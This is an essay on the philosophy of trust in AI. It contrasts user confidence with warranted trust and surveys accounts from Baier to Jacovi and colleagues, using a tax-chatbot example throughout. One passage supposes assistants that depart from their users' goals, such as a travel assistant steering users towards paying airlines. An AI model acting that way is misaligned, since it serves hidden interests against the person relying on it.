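# Warranted trust in AI systems: how it differs from user confidence and how assurance can support it

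## Trust, reliance, confidence and trustworthiness

Trust in an AI system is, roughly, a person's readiness to rely on it when they would lose something if it failed. Whether the system deserves that reliance is a separate question. People rely on systems that fail them and refuse systems that would have served them well. Philosophers developed most of the concepts for describing this gap by thinking about trust between people, such as trust in plumbers, doctors and friends.

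Suppose a self-employed decorator asks a chatbot her tax questions. It replies within seconds, in tidy paragraphs, and addresses her by name. Her sister uses it too. After a few weeks the decorator is confident in it and files her return using its figures, though she has never compared one of its answers with the tax authority's own guidance. The chatbot's speed, its tidy paragraphs and her sister's use of it would have been the same even if one answer in four had been wrong.

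The decorator has confidence, which here means how sure a user feels about a system, whatever the cause. The chatbot may be excellent on tax, but her confidence is not evidence either way. Whether she is right to rely on it depends on what the chatbot is like and on her reasons for relying on it.

### Trusting someone to do something

Trust is usually a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, this formulation comes from the political theorist Russell Hardin, and most philosophers treat it as the basic one. The philosopher Onora O'Neill makes the same point in her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, where she says that most people, if asked whether they trust fishmongers, would sensibly reply "To do what?" She would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach the reception class to read, but not to drive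 the school minibus. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) describes A as trusting B with some valued thing C, which shows that the third part also limits what B is trusted with. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant it kindly, because nobody entrusted her with decorating the nursery.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* sets out two arguments that trust need not involve a particular task. Paul Faulkner gives the example of an infant, who trusts its mother with no task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love, which hardly anyone would analyse as loving a person *for* something. These arguments have some force for families. But tax advice plainly involves a task, and leaving it out of the analysis does harm, because good evidence about one task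 can be poor evidence about another. The decorator learns very little about a chatbot's grasp of allowable expenses from seeing it write beautiful letters to her clients.

Holton defines relying on something happening as planning around the supposition that it will, which a person can do without being certain. The decorator relies on the chatbot from the moment she files, even if she has doubts. She is also exposed, because she will bear any penalty.

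Trusting someone means accepting that exposure, and a person who works hard enough to remove it stops trusting. If A trusts B to drive straight home after work and then secretly follows B's car, A no longer trusts B. Some precautions are compatible with trust. Parents who buy extra insurance before lending a teenager the car can still be trusting the teenager. O'Neill stated the limiting case of removing exposure in her 2002 Reith Lectures, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*: "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust."

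Some philosophers use the word "confidence" only for reliance backed by outside guarantees. An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001) applies it to a parent who claims to trust the family doctor. According to the essay, the parent really has confidence in the doctor's abilities, in the system that awarded the degree on the wall, and in the assumptions of American medicine. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't concern how sure the parent feels, which is the sense of "confidence" that matters for the decorator.

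Besides vulnerability, trust involves relying on the other party's competence and willingness, and either can fail on its own. Baier (1991), in *Trust*, her Tanner Lectures, describes an exercise in which one therapy patient says "Trust me!" and another falls backwards into his arms. The catcher may be willing but too weak to hold the other patient. The patient who is dropped is still right to be angry, partly with the therapist who arranged the exercise, even though nobody lied.

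### What trust adds to reliance

Baier gives two examples of people who rely without trusting. Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, she writes, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, much less betrayed them. In the other example, somebody has injected poison into food on a shop's shelves, and customers may go on buying there because they have no choice. Having lost their trust, they rely on the security guards and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits.

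The possibility of betrayal is therefore the usual mark of trust, though not a perfect one. Parents sometimes lend the car to a teenager they half expect to misuse it, hoping to encourage responsibility. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. If the teenager does misuse the car, the parents will more likely feel disappointed than betrayed.

Philosophers disagree about what trust involves beyond reliance that makes a failure a betrayal rather than just a disappointment. Some deny that it involves anything more. On what Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, to trust people is just to judge that the risk of relying on them is low, whatever their motives. Critics object, roughly, that by this standard Kant's neighbours trusted him when they relied on his regular walks to tell the time.

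Hardin bases trustworthiness on self-interest. B is trustworthy towards A when B wants their relationship to last and for that reason treats A's interests as part of B's own, which Hardin calls encapsulated interest. This fits much of ordinary commerce, where people know little about one another beyond what each stands to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contains a counterexample in which an employer treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He serves most of their interests in order to maintain the relationship, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. They could still rely on him, so Hardin seems to have described reliability rather than trustworthiness.

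Baier's own answer is that trust involves relying on another's goodwill. Her first approximation of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and feeling betrayed is the fitting response when the goodwill is missing. This account explains the employer case, but it has trouble with strangers, whom people trust for directions without supposing that the strangers feel any warmth towards them. Relying on goodwill is also not enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Zac Cogley therefore adds that A must believe B *owes* A goodwill, which the trickster does not believe. Jones tried widening "goodwill" to include conscientiousness and similar motives, but later gave up the theory because so wide a term means only that some positive motive is present.

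Katherine Hawley defines trust without reference to motives. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. In her example, a colleague always brings too much lunch. Someone who gets into the habit of eating the leftovers relies on the colleague, but can hardly complain on a day when there are none. If the two had been planning their lunches together, the colleague would owe an apology. Hawley's account also explains distrust better than Baier's does. People distrust a careless person without imagining any ill will, because they think that person has a commitment and will not keep it.

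Commitment accounts of trust also face counterexamples. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted man struggling in the water after his ship sank. He trusted the navy rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers did their duty, and he felt betrayed. If he did trust them, he trusted them to break a commitment. Joshua Kelsall (2024) keeps commitment but rejects reliance, arguing among other things that an account of trust as reliance cannot explain how people come to trust again after a betrayal.

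None of these accounts is generally accepted, and some philosophers have concluded that "trust" names several different things. The dispute makes little difference to the decorator's case, because all sides agree that B must be able to do X and must actually be going to do it, and her reasons for feeling sure are not evidence of either. Whether software could meet the further conditions, such as goodwill or commitment, is a separate question.

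### Deserving trust and having reason to trust

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the party they trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes well-grounded trust, where the trusted party is in fact trustworthy, from justified trust, where it is reasonable for the person to trust, for instance because their trust rests on good evidence.

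Either can occur without the other. An employer who checks a candidate's references with care, and hires an embezzler because the references were expert forgeries, had justified trust that was not well-grounded. The decorator may be in the opposite position. If her chatbot happens to be excellent on tax, her trust is well-grounded and she has no good reason for it. She is lucky. (The encyclopedia uses "warranted" broadly enough to cover both conditions; a stricter sense requires trustworthiness itself to have caused the trust, which rules out luck of her kind.)

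Accounts of trust also differ on what counts as a good reason. Hardin holds that a rational truster roughly estimates how likely the other party is to prove trustworthy and corrects the estimate as new evidence comes in. Others find this too demanding, because people respond to body language and long histories that they can't put into words. On their view, trust is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the truster can't say what the process was. But it seems that someone about to become seriously vulnerable should be able to give reasons. The decorator's trust is poorly justified on either view. She has made no estimate from evidence, and her process is unreliable because tidy paragraphs would have led her to trust a bad chatbot just as readily.

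A patient in an emergency room may do well to trust the physicians simply because it keeps her calm. Pamela Hieronymi argues that this kind of benefit cannot be a reason for trust in the full sense, because it has no bearing on whether the trusted person is trustworthy. She seems right, at least where accuracy is what matters. The decorator would sleep better if she trusted the chatbot, but that is not evidence that its answers are accurate.

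Baier suggests testing A's trust in B by asking whether it would survive if A learned what B was relying on to keep it. If B has been relying on a threat, or on A's not finding something out, the trust probably would not survive. The decorator can apply a version of this test by asking herself whether she would feel as sure of the chatbot if she saw plainly that its manner had persuaded her.

### Why more trust is the wrong aim

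O'Neill wants more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, so the proper aim is for people to place trust intelligently and, just as much, to refuse it intelligently. She calls simply increasing trust "a stupid aim", although public discussion tends to treat low trust as the problem and more trust as the solution.

Her 2009 lecture to auditors, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, compares two cases that show why it matters whom and what people trust. Investors, many of them supposedly shrewd professionals, gave billions to the financier Bernard Madoff, who stole the money. In the same years, some parents, particularly in Germany and Britain, refused the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than the disease. Since the investors trusted too much and the parents too little, a campaign that raised everyone's trust would have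 helped the children but ruined more investors.

Surveys of trust cannot distinguish these cases because they measure attitudes, which people can hold regardless of the evidence. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll that O'Neill cites, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Someone in the 90% might still reasonably mistrust a particular doctor who had treated them badly. What people tell pollsters can also differ from what they do. Many people who say they are suspicious of institutions keep using their services even when they have alternatives, whereas people who really mistrust the tap water boil it or buy bottled water.

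One person's trust in a system also gives another person little evidence that it is trustworthy. O'Neill imagines an advertisement claiming that 50,000 consumers of a biscuit can't be wrong, and answers that "they jolly well can". Likewise, unless the decorator's sister has checked the chatbot's tax answers herself, her confidence in them is no evidence that they are correct.

O'Neill wants people to judge trustworthiness directly, by asking whether the other party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter concerned. She would not trust some of her competent, honest friends to post a letter, for example, because they forget. The auditors' lecture adds motivation to the list. This approach is appealing largely because people can use it without settling the disagreement between Baier and Hawley. But evidence is hard to get because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness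 to succeed, which makes trustworthiness much harder to measure than trust.

Victoria McGeer argues that trusting someone in the hope that they will prove trustworthy can help make them so, as the parents with the car intend, and that such trust is rational when the other person is likely to respond to it. This is a real but narrow exception to O'Neill's view that evidence should come before trust, because it applies only where being trusted changes what the trusted party does. Being trusted did not make Madoff honest, and the decorator's trust will not correct a wrong figure.

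Baier worries that trust may not survive an inspection of its grounds. This is often true among friends, and demanding receipts from a spouse does some damage. But O'Neill holds that "well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance", and her advice is better for dealing with strangers and institutions. The decorator could check five of the chatbot's answers against the official guidance in an evening, without wronging anyone.

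O'Neill thinks "rebuilding trust" misdescribes the task, because trust is something other people give. Those who want it can only be trustworthy and provide usable evidence that they are. Her example is the shop where she buys her socks, which takes them back without asking questions. She says the shop has given her very good evidence by making itself vulnerable to her. The policy is good evidence that the shop believes in its socks, but the shop could be mistaken in good faith, like the friends O'Neill mentions who are very confident that they can do certain things but overestimate their own competence.

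## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

The decorator relied on her chatbot when she filed her return, but philosophers disagree about whether she can trust it. Some hold that software, however accurate, is the wrong kind of thing to trust.

The disagreement became public in 2019, when the European Commission's expert group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. One of the group's 52 members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because, he argued, only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints this part of his article.

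### The category-error argument

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reject Metzinger's conclusion but lay out the reasoning behind it fairly:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards the person trusting it, or keeps its moral obligations to them.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
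3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

On this argument, AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, and applying either word to them is a category error. A confidence trickster is untrustworthy because he has bad motives, whereas a chatbot, on the same argument, has no motives at all.

The conclusion is true if both premises are, and Ryan (2020) defends them in *In AI We Trust*. He lists five components of trust: A is confident that B will do X, believes B is competent to do it, is vulnerable to B, could feel betrayed by B, and thinks B will act from goodwill or from a normative commitment to A. AI systems can satisfy the first three. A passenger may be confident in a self-driving car, believe it competent and risk her life in it. But Ryan thinks the car can only disappoint her, not betray her. He uses an example from Herman Tavani, who imagines rushing his wife to hospital in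 a car whose robot chauffeur will not drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down, but admits it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because the robot's software gave it no other option.

On risk-assessment views, trust does not depend on motives, so AI systems can still be trusted. Ryan replies that this is only reliance, and he would replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". His reply assumes that only a motive could distinguish trust from reliance, and his opponents deny this.

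In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al (2023) gives a reason for a concept of trust that excludes machines. Drawing on work by Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson on what trust is for, Al argues that people are vulnerable because they need one another's help. Trust reduces this vulnerability because a trustworthy friend treats being counted on as an extra reason to help. Machines don't respond to trust this way. Al notes in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that expecting a car not to break down does nothing to prevent a breakdown, and that YouTube's algorithm will not recommend better videos to people who trust it.

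Responsiveness also explains why people can trust some things that are not human. A dog can respond to its owner's trust, and so can the people who make up an institution. Al thinks a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if its care were perfect.

The argument is harder to apply to chatbots than to cars. A chatbot's answer depends on everything the user has typed, so if the decorator writes that she is about to file her return based on a figure, the answer may change. Al could reply that her sentence is just another input and gives the chatbot no reason to do anything. Al also limits the claim to narrow AI, which Ryan defines as a system for specific or limited tasks, and a general-purpose chatbot does not clearly fit that definition. Experiments are needed to find out whether telling a system that someone is counting on it makes its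 answers more careful. If it does, trust would have some of the effects Jones describes, whatever was happening inside the machine.

### Who gets the blame

The critics also fear that talk of trusting AI protects the people responsible for it. Metzinger described the trustworthy-AI narrative as a way of developing future markets, with ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". In *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, Freiman (2022) warns that people who keep using the phrase risk assigning responsibility to agents that nobody can hold responsible. Al adds that blaming a friend may change how she behaves, but blaming Google Maps has no effect on the next route it suggests.

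Ryan argues that any company selling a product has a duty to make sure it does not harm people, and that greater autonomy in the product does not cancel this duty. He is replying to Andreas Matthias, who argued that when a machine learns and acts on its own, nobody has enough control over its actions to take responsibility for them. Ryan thinks it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car's own decision-making system caused it.

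Ryan is right about the carmaker, but the worry about blame is separate from the category-error argument. *Intentional machines*, a defence of trust in medical AI by Starke and colleagues, likewise distinguishes the claim that people *cannot* trust AI from the claim that they *should not*. If the phrase "trustworthy AI" helped companies escape blame, that would be a reason to drop it even if it made sense. But the phrase may not have that effect. Ryan reports that makers of self-driving vehicles were accepting responsibility, and they can go on doing so whatever their passengers say about trusting the car. Metzinger's position softened a little. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background in 2020, he and Mark Coeckelbergh repeated the conceptual objection but called the Commission's sustained emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable".

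### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen denies the first premise, at least as a claim about all trust. He thinks people can trust a rope, the ground or a search engine without supposing that it has motives. To trust X to do P, in his sense, is to have "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept straight away that X will do P and to turn aside questions about whether to go on accepting it. Strong evidence can still overcome this disposition, and people can hold the attitude more or less firmly.

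A novice climber relies completely on her rope, since she will die if it snaps, but she can't stop worrying about it. An experienced climber gives the rope no thought. Both rely on the rope, but only the experienced climber trusts it. Nguyen noticed the same difference in himself after another driver hit him head-on. He still relied on other drivers and would have rated their goodwill as highly as before, but he could no longer take them for granted. The example is awkward for Baier and Jones because he lost his trust without changing his opinion of other people's motives.

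Nguyen also explains why people can feel betrayed by things. Survivors of earthquakes sometimes write that the ground betrayed them. Nguyen isn't suggesting that anyone should blame the ground, but he argues that even if the betrayal is a metaphor, something must explain why people use it. His explanation is that when people trust a thing, they bring it inside their own agency, so that it works like their hands or memory. When it fails, the shock is like finding that their own memory has failed.

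Nguyen presents this as one of several forms of trust, so he can agree with Ryan that software has no goodwill and still hold that people trust it. His account describes something real that "reliance" leaves out, though critics may say it changes the subject.

 The decorator trusts her chatbot in exactly this sense, because she has stopped questioning its figures.

Trust of this kind need not rest on any reasons. One of Nguyen's clearest examples is a toddler who eats whatever his father hands him. So the decorator may trust the chatbot without any warrant, and because she has stopped questioning it, she is less likely to discover that the warrant is missing.

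*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware"), a 2023 paper, accepts that people can trust AI in Nguyen's sense but argues that they should never do so blindly, however well the AI is designed. It argues that users should maintain epistemic vigilance, which it defines as a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude when signs of malfunction appear. This does not require users to actively look for such signs, which would be incompatible with trust.

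Users may find it hard to be vigilant on request. Levy's *In trust we trust* discusses hoax submissions to journals and a faked identity on social media, and argues that people cannot intentionally reduce how much they trust in such contexts. If the same holds for chatbots, warning users to be careful will achieve little. Users also need signs that something is wrong. A climber can see that a rope is fraying, but a chatbot may set out a wrong tax allowance as neatly as a right one. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* compares the ways people judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new difficulty. The decorator would probably have to find the warning sign outside the conversation, in the official guidance or a published error rate.

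### Choosing a concept of trust

Nguyen and Baier classify some cases differently. Baier says that Kant's neighbours merely relied on his walks, but on Nguyen's account they trusted him as soon as they stopped wondering whether he would appear. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, doubts that intuitions can settle such conflicts and instead asks what concept of trust it would be best for people to have, an approach known as conceptual engineering.

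Viehoff sets four tests for a concept of trust. It should separate trust from reliance, explain how trust can be rational and support cooperation, make sense of the feeling of betrayal, and account for distrust. A concept limited to agents and Nguyen's concept both separate trust from reliance, but in different ways. The first helps people see whom they can motivate by trusting them, while the second helps them see where they have stopped checking. Viehoff concludes that if everyone shared one concept and knew what they were doing, it would not matter which one they chose.

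However, people do not all share one concept of trust, and Viehoff thinks the critics have overlooked a drawback of theirs. If a chatbot is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, then a person who says she distrusts it is as confused as one who says she trusts it. People who adopt the critics' concept therefore lose a useful way of objecting to a machine.

The critics can reply that the objector may call the machine unreliable and direct her distrust at the people behind it. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) describes cases where the social setting gives someone good reason to believe that others are using an AI system against her interests. Ryan and Al can accept her distrust, since it concerns how people use the system. But "unreliable" would be the wrong word for the system, because it may do exactly what its owner wants every time. The narrow vocabulary can express her complaint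 only if she also says whose purposes the system reliably serves.

### Trust in the people behind the system

Another reply is that users trust a system's makers through the system. Philip Nickel, whose account Viehoff summarises, says that to trust something is to give it discretion over a matter of value and to expect that it ought to serve its purpose. A doctor who gives a diagnostic program this discretion literally trusts the program, but if it fails, she blames the designers.

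Ryan and Al reject the claim about the program but accept most of the rest, so the two camps agree on more than you would expect from their slogans. Ryan says that eBay users rely on the website and its algorithms, and trust the company and its people. Tumminelli, Caltagirone and colleagues (2025) similarly place trustworthiness in a network where humans still play a fundamental part, rather than in the artefact alone.

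Nguyen objects that trust in an object often cannot be reduced to trust in its makers. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know whether that particular rope is still sound, and she cannot learn this from the manufacturer's good intentions. The people who build machine-learning systems may not understand how their products work inside. The objection seems right, because the company behind the decorator's chatbot, like O'Neill's sock shop, could be honest and still be mistaken about its product.

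### Reliance first

In 2025 the debate shifted towards reliance, which both camps accept. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) divide trust into reliance and an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility, and survey the arguments about each. They find two main ways of justifying reliance on an algorithm's results. Supporters of transparency want to reveal how the algorithm works. Computational reliabilists accept that its workings may stay opaque and look for indicators of reliability, such as technical robustness and compatibility with established scientific practice in computing.

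Philosophers also disagree about whether a good record is enough for trust. Baron claims that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable AI system if they have sound inductive evidence. Fan answers that the system's opacity rules this out, but *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. If Baron is right, the decorator can appropriately trust her chatbot without understanding how it works, provided she has sound evidence of a good record on questions like hers.

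In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) gives up the search for an extra factor that distinguishes trust from reliance. Philosophers have not agreed on one for trust between people, so Ferrario sees no reason to start from one when discussing machines. Ferrario treats trust as a property of reliance that varies in degree. All reliance involves some trust, and trust rises as the user spends less effort monitoring the system or becomes more confident in it.

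Ferrario gives the example of Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all follow the system when it is right and override it when it is wrong. But Bob also studies the documentation closely, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and gets a data engineer to build him a special interface. He puts in far more effort than his colleagues to get the same results, so he trusts the system less.

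Researchers can measure this, but a careless person also does little monitoring, and by that measure the decorator trusts her chatbot a great deal. Ferrario therefore says that reliance should be not only efficient but also appropriate, as Bob's is, and calibrated, which means that people rely on the system because of its objective capabilities. Only these two added requirements distinguish Bob's colleagues from the decorator. Both depend on how accurate the system is, and Ferrario grants that a user typically cannot check a prediction's accuracy when deciding.

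### Systems that pursue goals

Ryan and Al wrote about narrow AI and drew comparisons with cars, lifts and recommendation algorithms. Zanotti and colleagues mention that future systems might acquire intentions and free will, but set this aside as conjecture. Systems that carry out long tasks pose a more immediate difficulty.

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) discusses assistants that take many actions over an extended period to reach a goal, without the user specifying each one. For example, a user might ask an assistant to plan a birthday party, and it might pay for the venue from her bank account. Such assistants had mostly yet to be built when the paper appeared. Manzini and colleagues argue that AI systems are not "mere tools", because they can act in ways that depart from the goals of their users and even of their developers.

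This does not refute the category-error argument. Booking a venue does not require goodwill, and Manzini and colleagues agree that AI systems cannot truly betray anyone. Donati (2025), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, likewise argues against both dismissing trust in autonomous agents altogether and applying "genuine" trust to them.

The long tasks do change what "reliable" means. A hammer is reliable if it works. An assistant that chooses its own steps may also fail by competently carrying out a plan the user did not want, perhaps because it misinterpreted her instructions. The first kind of failure resembles a person's lack of competence and the second a lack of willingness, even if assistants have no feelings. A critic can still say that people only rely on such systems, but will have to ask what goals the systems pursue as well as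 how skilfully they pursue them.

Manzini and colleagues give a different reason for speaking of trust in AI systems, which is that trust involves uncertainty and these systems are uncertain. But uncertainty alone does not turn reliance into trust. A farmer who plants in the hope of rain relies on uncertain weather without trusting it in any sense that Baier or Al would recognise.

### Assistants and their developers

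Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research argue that a user who trusts an AI assistant is also trusting its developer, and that she needs to consider the competence and alignment of both. By alignment they mean fit with her values and interests. The assistant must be able to do what it is supposed to do and must be aligned with her. The developer must have the skill to build such an assistant, and the motives and commitments to align it with her.

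Any of these can fail while the others hold. An assistant may be unable to carry out one step of a long task safely. A medical assistant may give convincing but dangerous advice, which its developer never intended, after being trained further on posts from a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss their symptoms. A travel assistant may favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to the user, who thinks of it as something like a friend booking her holiday. The travel assistant is doing what its developer wants, but the developer's interests conflict with the user's. Testing whether it can book flights correctly would not reveal this conflict.

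Users can seldom discover these things for themselves, so Manzini and colleagues ask for evidence at three levels. Design evidence covers safety and alignment research, and evaluations of both what the assistant can do and how people respond to it. For example, a friendly manner might help a child work with an AI tutor, but developers should check that it does not mislead the child about the tutor's competence. Design evidence is insufficient because developers cannot foresee every use, and assistants acting for different people may conflict, as when two try to book the same concert tickets.

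A developer can publish precise claims about its assistant that others can test, set up testing teams separate from those that build it, and monitor it after release. But a company also has commercial aims, and Manzini and colleagues point to the tobacco companies that misled customers about smoking and to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They therefore add outside governance, in which regulators, auditors and standards bodies check the developer's own monitoring and give users a way to seek redress. It may still be unclear who should answer for a failure when one company builds the underlying model and another turns it into an assistant.

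Manzini and colleagues accept that evidence from all three levels is a signal of trustworthiness, not proof. They also leave open how much evaluation is enough, and whose interests an assistant should serve when a user's own wishes would harm her or others. Their account is still the most useful of those above for an ordinary user, because under it she needs to ask about both the travel company's payments and the booking software's errors, and a good answer about one does not settle the other.

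### Where each view looks for evidence

If Ryan and Al are right, the decorator should ask whether the company that runs her chatbot takes responsibility for wrong answers, and whether her relying on the company gives anyone there a reason to take more care. According to Nguyen's account, she should consider this particular chatbot in its present version, and her own habit of not checking it. According to Ferrario, she should compare the effort she spends on checking with how often she follows right answers and rejects wrong ones. According to Manzini and colleagues, she should also ask whether the company gains anything by steering her towards one answer.

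On any of these views, she needs to know how often the chatbot is right about tax. A company that accepts full responsibility may still have built a chatbot that gets allowable expenses wrong, and a user who is alert to every warning sign can't spot an error that looks like a correct answer. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues argue in *Before and beyond trust* that trust is at best an ineffective basis for the public's relationship with medical AI, and propose reliance instead. Patients who relied on a medical AI system without trusting it would still need evidence that its diagnoses were accurate.

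## Testing whether trust is warranted

The decorator would have felt just as sure of her chatbot if it had got one tax answer in four wrong. Her case suggests a general test for trust, which is to make a system worse and see whether people trust it less. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) based a definition of warranted trust on this idea, and researchers who measure trust in AI have used or disputed that definition since.

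### Contracts and causes

Jacovi and colleagues begin with the contract, the specific behaviour that a person trusts a system to maintain. They adapt the idea from Hawley's account of trust as relying on a commitment. For a tax chatbot, giving accurate answers could be one contract and keeping clients' names private another, and the chatbot might keep either while breaking the other. Contracts also depend on context, since a model that classifies medical samples well may do badly on samples with features that were rare in its training data.

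A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract. A person trusts the system to do so if she believes it can and accepts vulnerability to its actions. By this definition, asking people in an experiment whether they trust a model with a task does not measure trust if an error would not harm them.

Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. This holds if changing the system's capability could, at least in theory, change the person's trust. The same test applies to distrust, and Jacovi and colleagues think developers should want people to distrust a system that can't keep its contract.

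Their main example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better models and better-looking interfaces, so the two often occur together although neither causes the other. A user who trusts a model because of its interface would still trust it if the model got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent and nothing goes wrong for her.

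The contract has to be explicit because an overall accuracy figure can hide what a user could safely rely on. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a yes-or-no classifier that is right half the time. Suppose it predicts whether people will repay loans, and is right about 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, in equal numbers. A loan officer who knows this can anticipate when the model will be right. Without any change to the model, she can follow it for salaried applicants, reverse it for self-employed ones, and be right 80% of the time.

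### Cutting the accuracy in secret

Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust in an AI system, changing how trustworthy the system really is, and then measuring their trust again. The amount their trust changes indicates how far it was warranted.

Suppose a company tests two interfaces to the same tax chatbot, using volunteers who earn money for correct returns. The polished interface has tidy paragraphs and a friendly tone. The scorecard interface is plainer, but after every ten questions it shows how many of the chatbot's answers were right. The company then secretly cuts the chatbot's accuracy from 90% to 60%.

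| Interface | Answers accepted at 90% accuracy | Answers accepted at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 85% | 84% |
| Scorecard | 85% | 62% |

Before the accuracy cut, both groups of volunteers accepted answers at the same rate, so a company that measured only acceptance would have had no reason to prefer either interface. After the cut, acceptance fell by 23 points with the scorecard interface and by one point with the polished one. Volunteers using the polished interface still accepted 84 of every 100 answers. If they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, about 34 of those 84 were wrong.

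Acceptance might fall because volunteers get tired, so the company should keep the accuracy at 90% for a comparison group. Volunteers who know some tax law will also reject answers they can see are wrong, which lowers acceptance even if their opinion of the chatbot stays the same. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, describes experiments that avoid this problem. Participants get to know two systems, one of which the researchers have made worse, for example by adding random noise. They then choose which system to rely on for each new task before seeing its answer. In another version, each participant sees only one system and chooses whether to rely on it or do the task herself.

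### Intrinsic and extrinsic trust

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways a system's capability can cause trust. The first, intrinsic trust, comes from seeing how the system reasons, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. The user must understand the system's real reasoning, and it must match her own idea of good reasoning about the task. A small decision tree is easy to read, but a layperson with no idea how an expert would approach the problem gains no intrinsic trust from reading it. Users don't always need much expertise, though, since most people would object to a model that judged a text by counting its commas.

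Extrinsic trust comes from how the system performs, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. A user can base it on an expert's opinion, the system's record in real use or its results on a set of test questions. Testers can also choose questions to suit one contract, for example by comparing a model's accuracy for people of different races. Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as trust in the evaluation. A good score warrants trust only if a system that could not keep the contract would have failed the test.

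The decorator could hardly use the intrinsic route, because she would have less need of a chatbot if she knew how to work out allowable expenses. A published error rate for the chatbot on self-employed people's tax returns would be more useful to her.

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, doubt that explanations can warrant trust in AI, even for experts. They hold that trusting a system involves doing little to monitor it. A physician who uses explanations to check suspicious outputs is monitoring the AI. Her checks make the pair more reliable, but not the AI itself. Patients may then have reason to trust the pair, partly because the physician does not trust the AI completely. Ferrario and Loi accept that developers can use explanations to find and fix errors, but in that case the improved accuracy, rather than the explanations, justifies the physician's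 trust.

This seems right about explanations of single answers, but less convincing about general facts such as the comma-counting, which could give a physician good reason to stop using a model altogether.

### Trust with the right cause and the wrong reason

The definition of warranted trust, read literally, is all-or-nothing. Trust under the polished interface changed by one point when accuracy fell, so it counts as warranted if that change is not just noise. The size of the change is more informative than whether the trust counts as warranted. Jacovi and colleagues accept that trust can vary by degrees, but they think the bigger complication is that people trust a system with many things at once. Contracts deal with this well, but they don't help with differences of degree within one contract. Miller, who helped write the original definition, later conceded that a probability might represent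 trust better than a yes or no.

Jacovi and colleagues also claim that trust is ethically desirable only if it is warranted. Ferrario and Loi call this too extreme because unwarranted trust sometimes benefits everyone involved. The emergency-room patient who trusts her physicians because it keeps her calm may be an example. But unwarranted trust doesn't adjust when a system gets worse, and this defect stays hidden while the system is good. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and a user whose trust came from the interface will trust it as much as before.

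A more serious difficulty is that a model's capability can cause a user to trust it for a bad reason. For example, a more capable tax model may find more of the relevant rules and therefore write longer answers. A user who trusts long answers because they look scholarly will trust the model less if its capability falls and its answers shrink. Her trust passes the causal test, even though a weak model that padded its answers would still fool her.

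Ferrario and Loi therefore also require trust to rest on a justified belief that the system will keep its contracts, a belief that would change if the system's capability changed. A physician could justify the belief by comparing many of the AI's diagnoses with those she would have made without it. In their contrasting example, a physician stops checking an AI's outputs because a new function lets him look at summary statistics of its training data. They class his trust as warranted but not justified.

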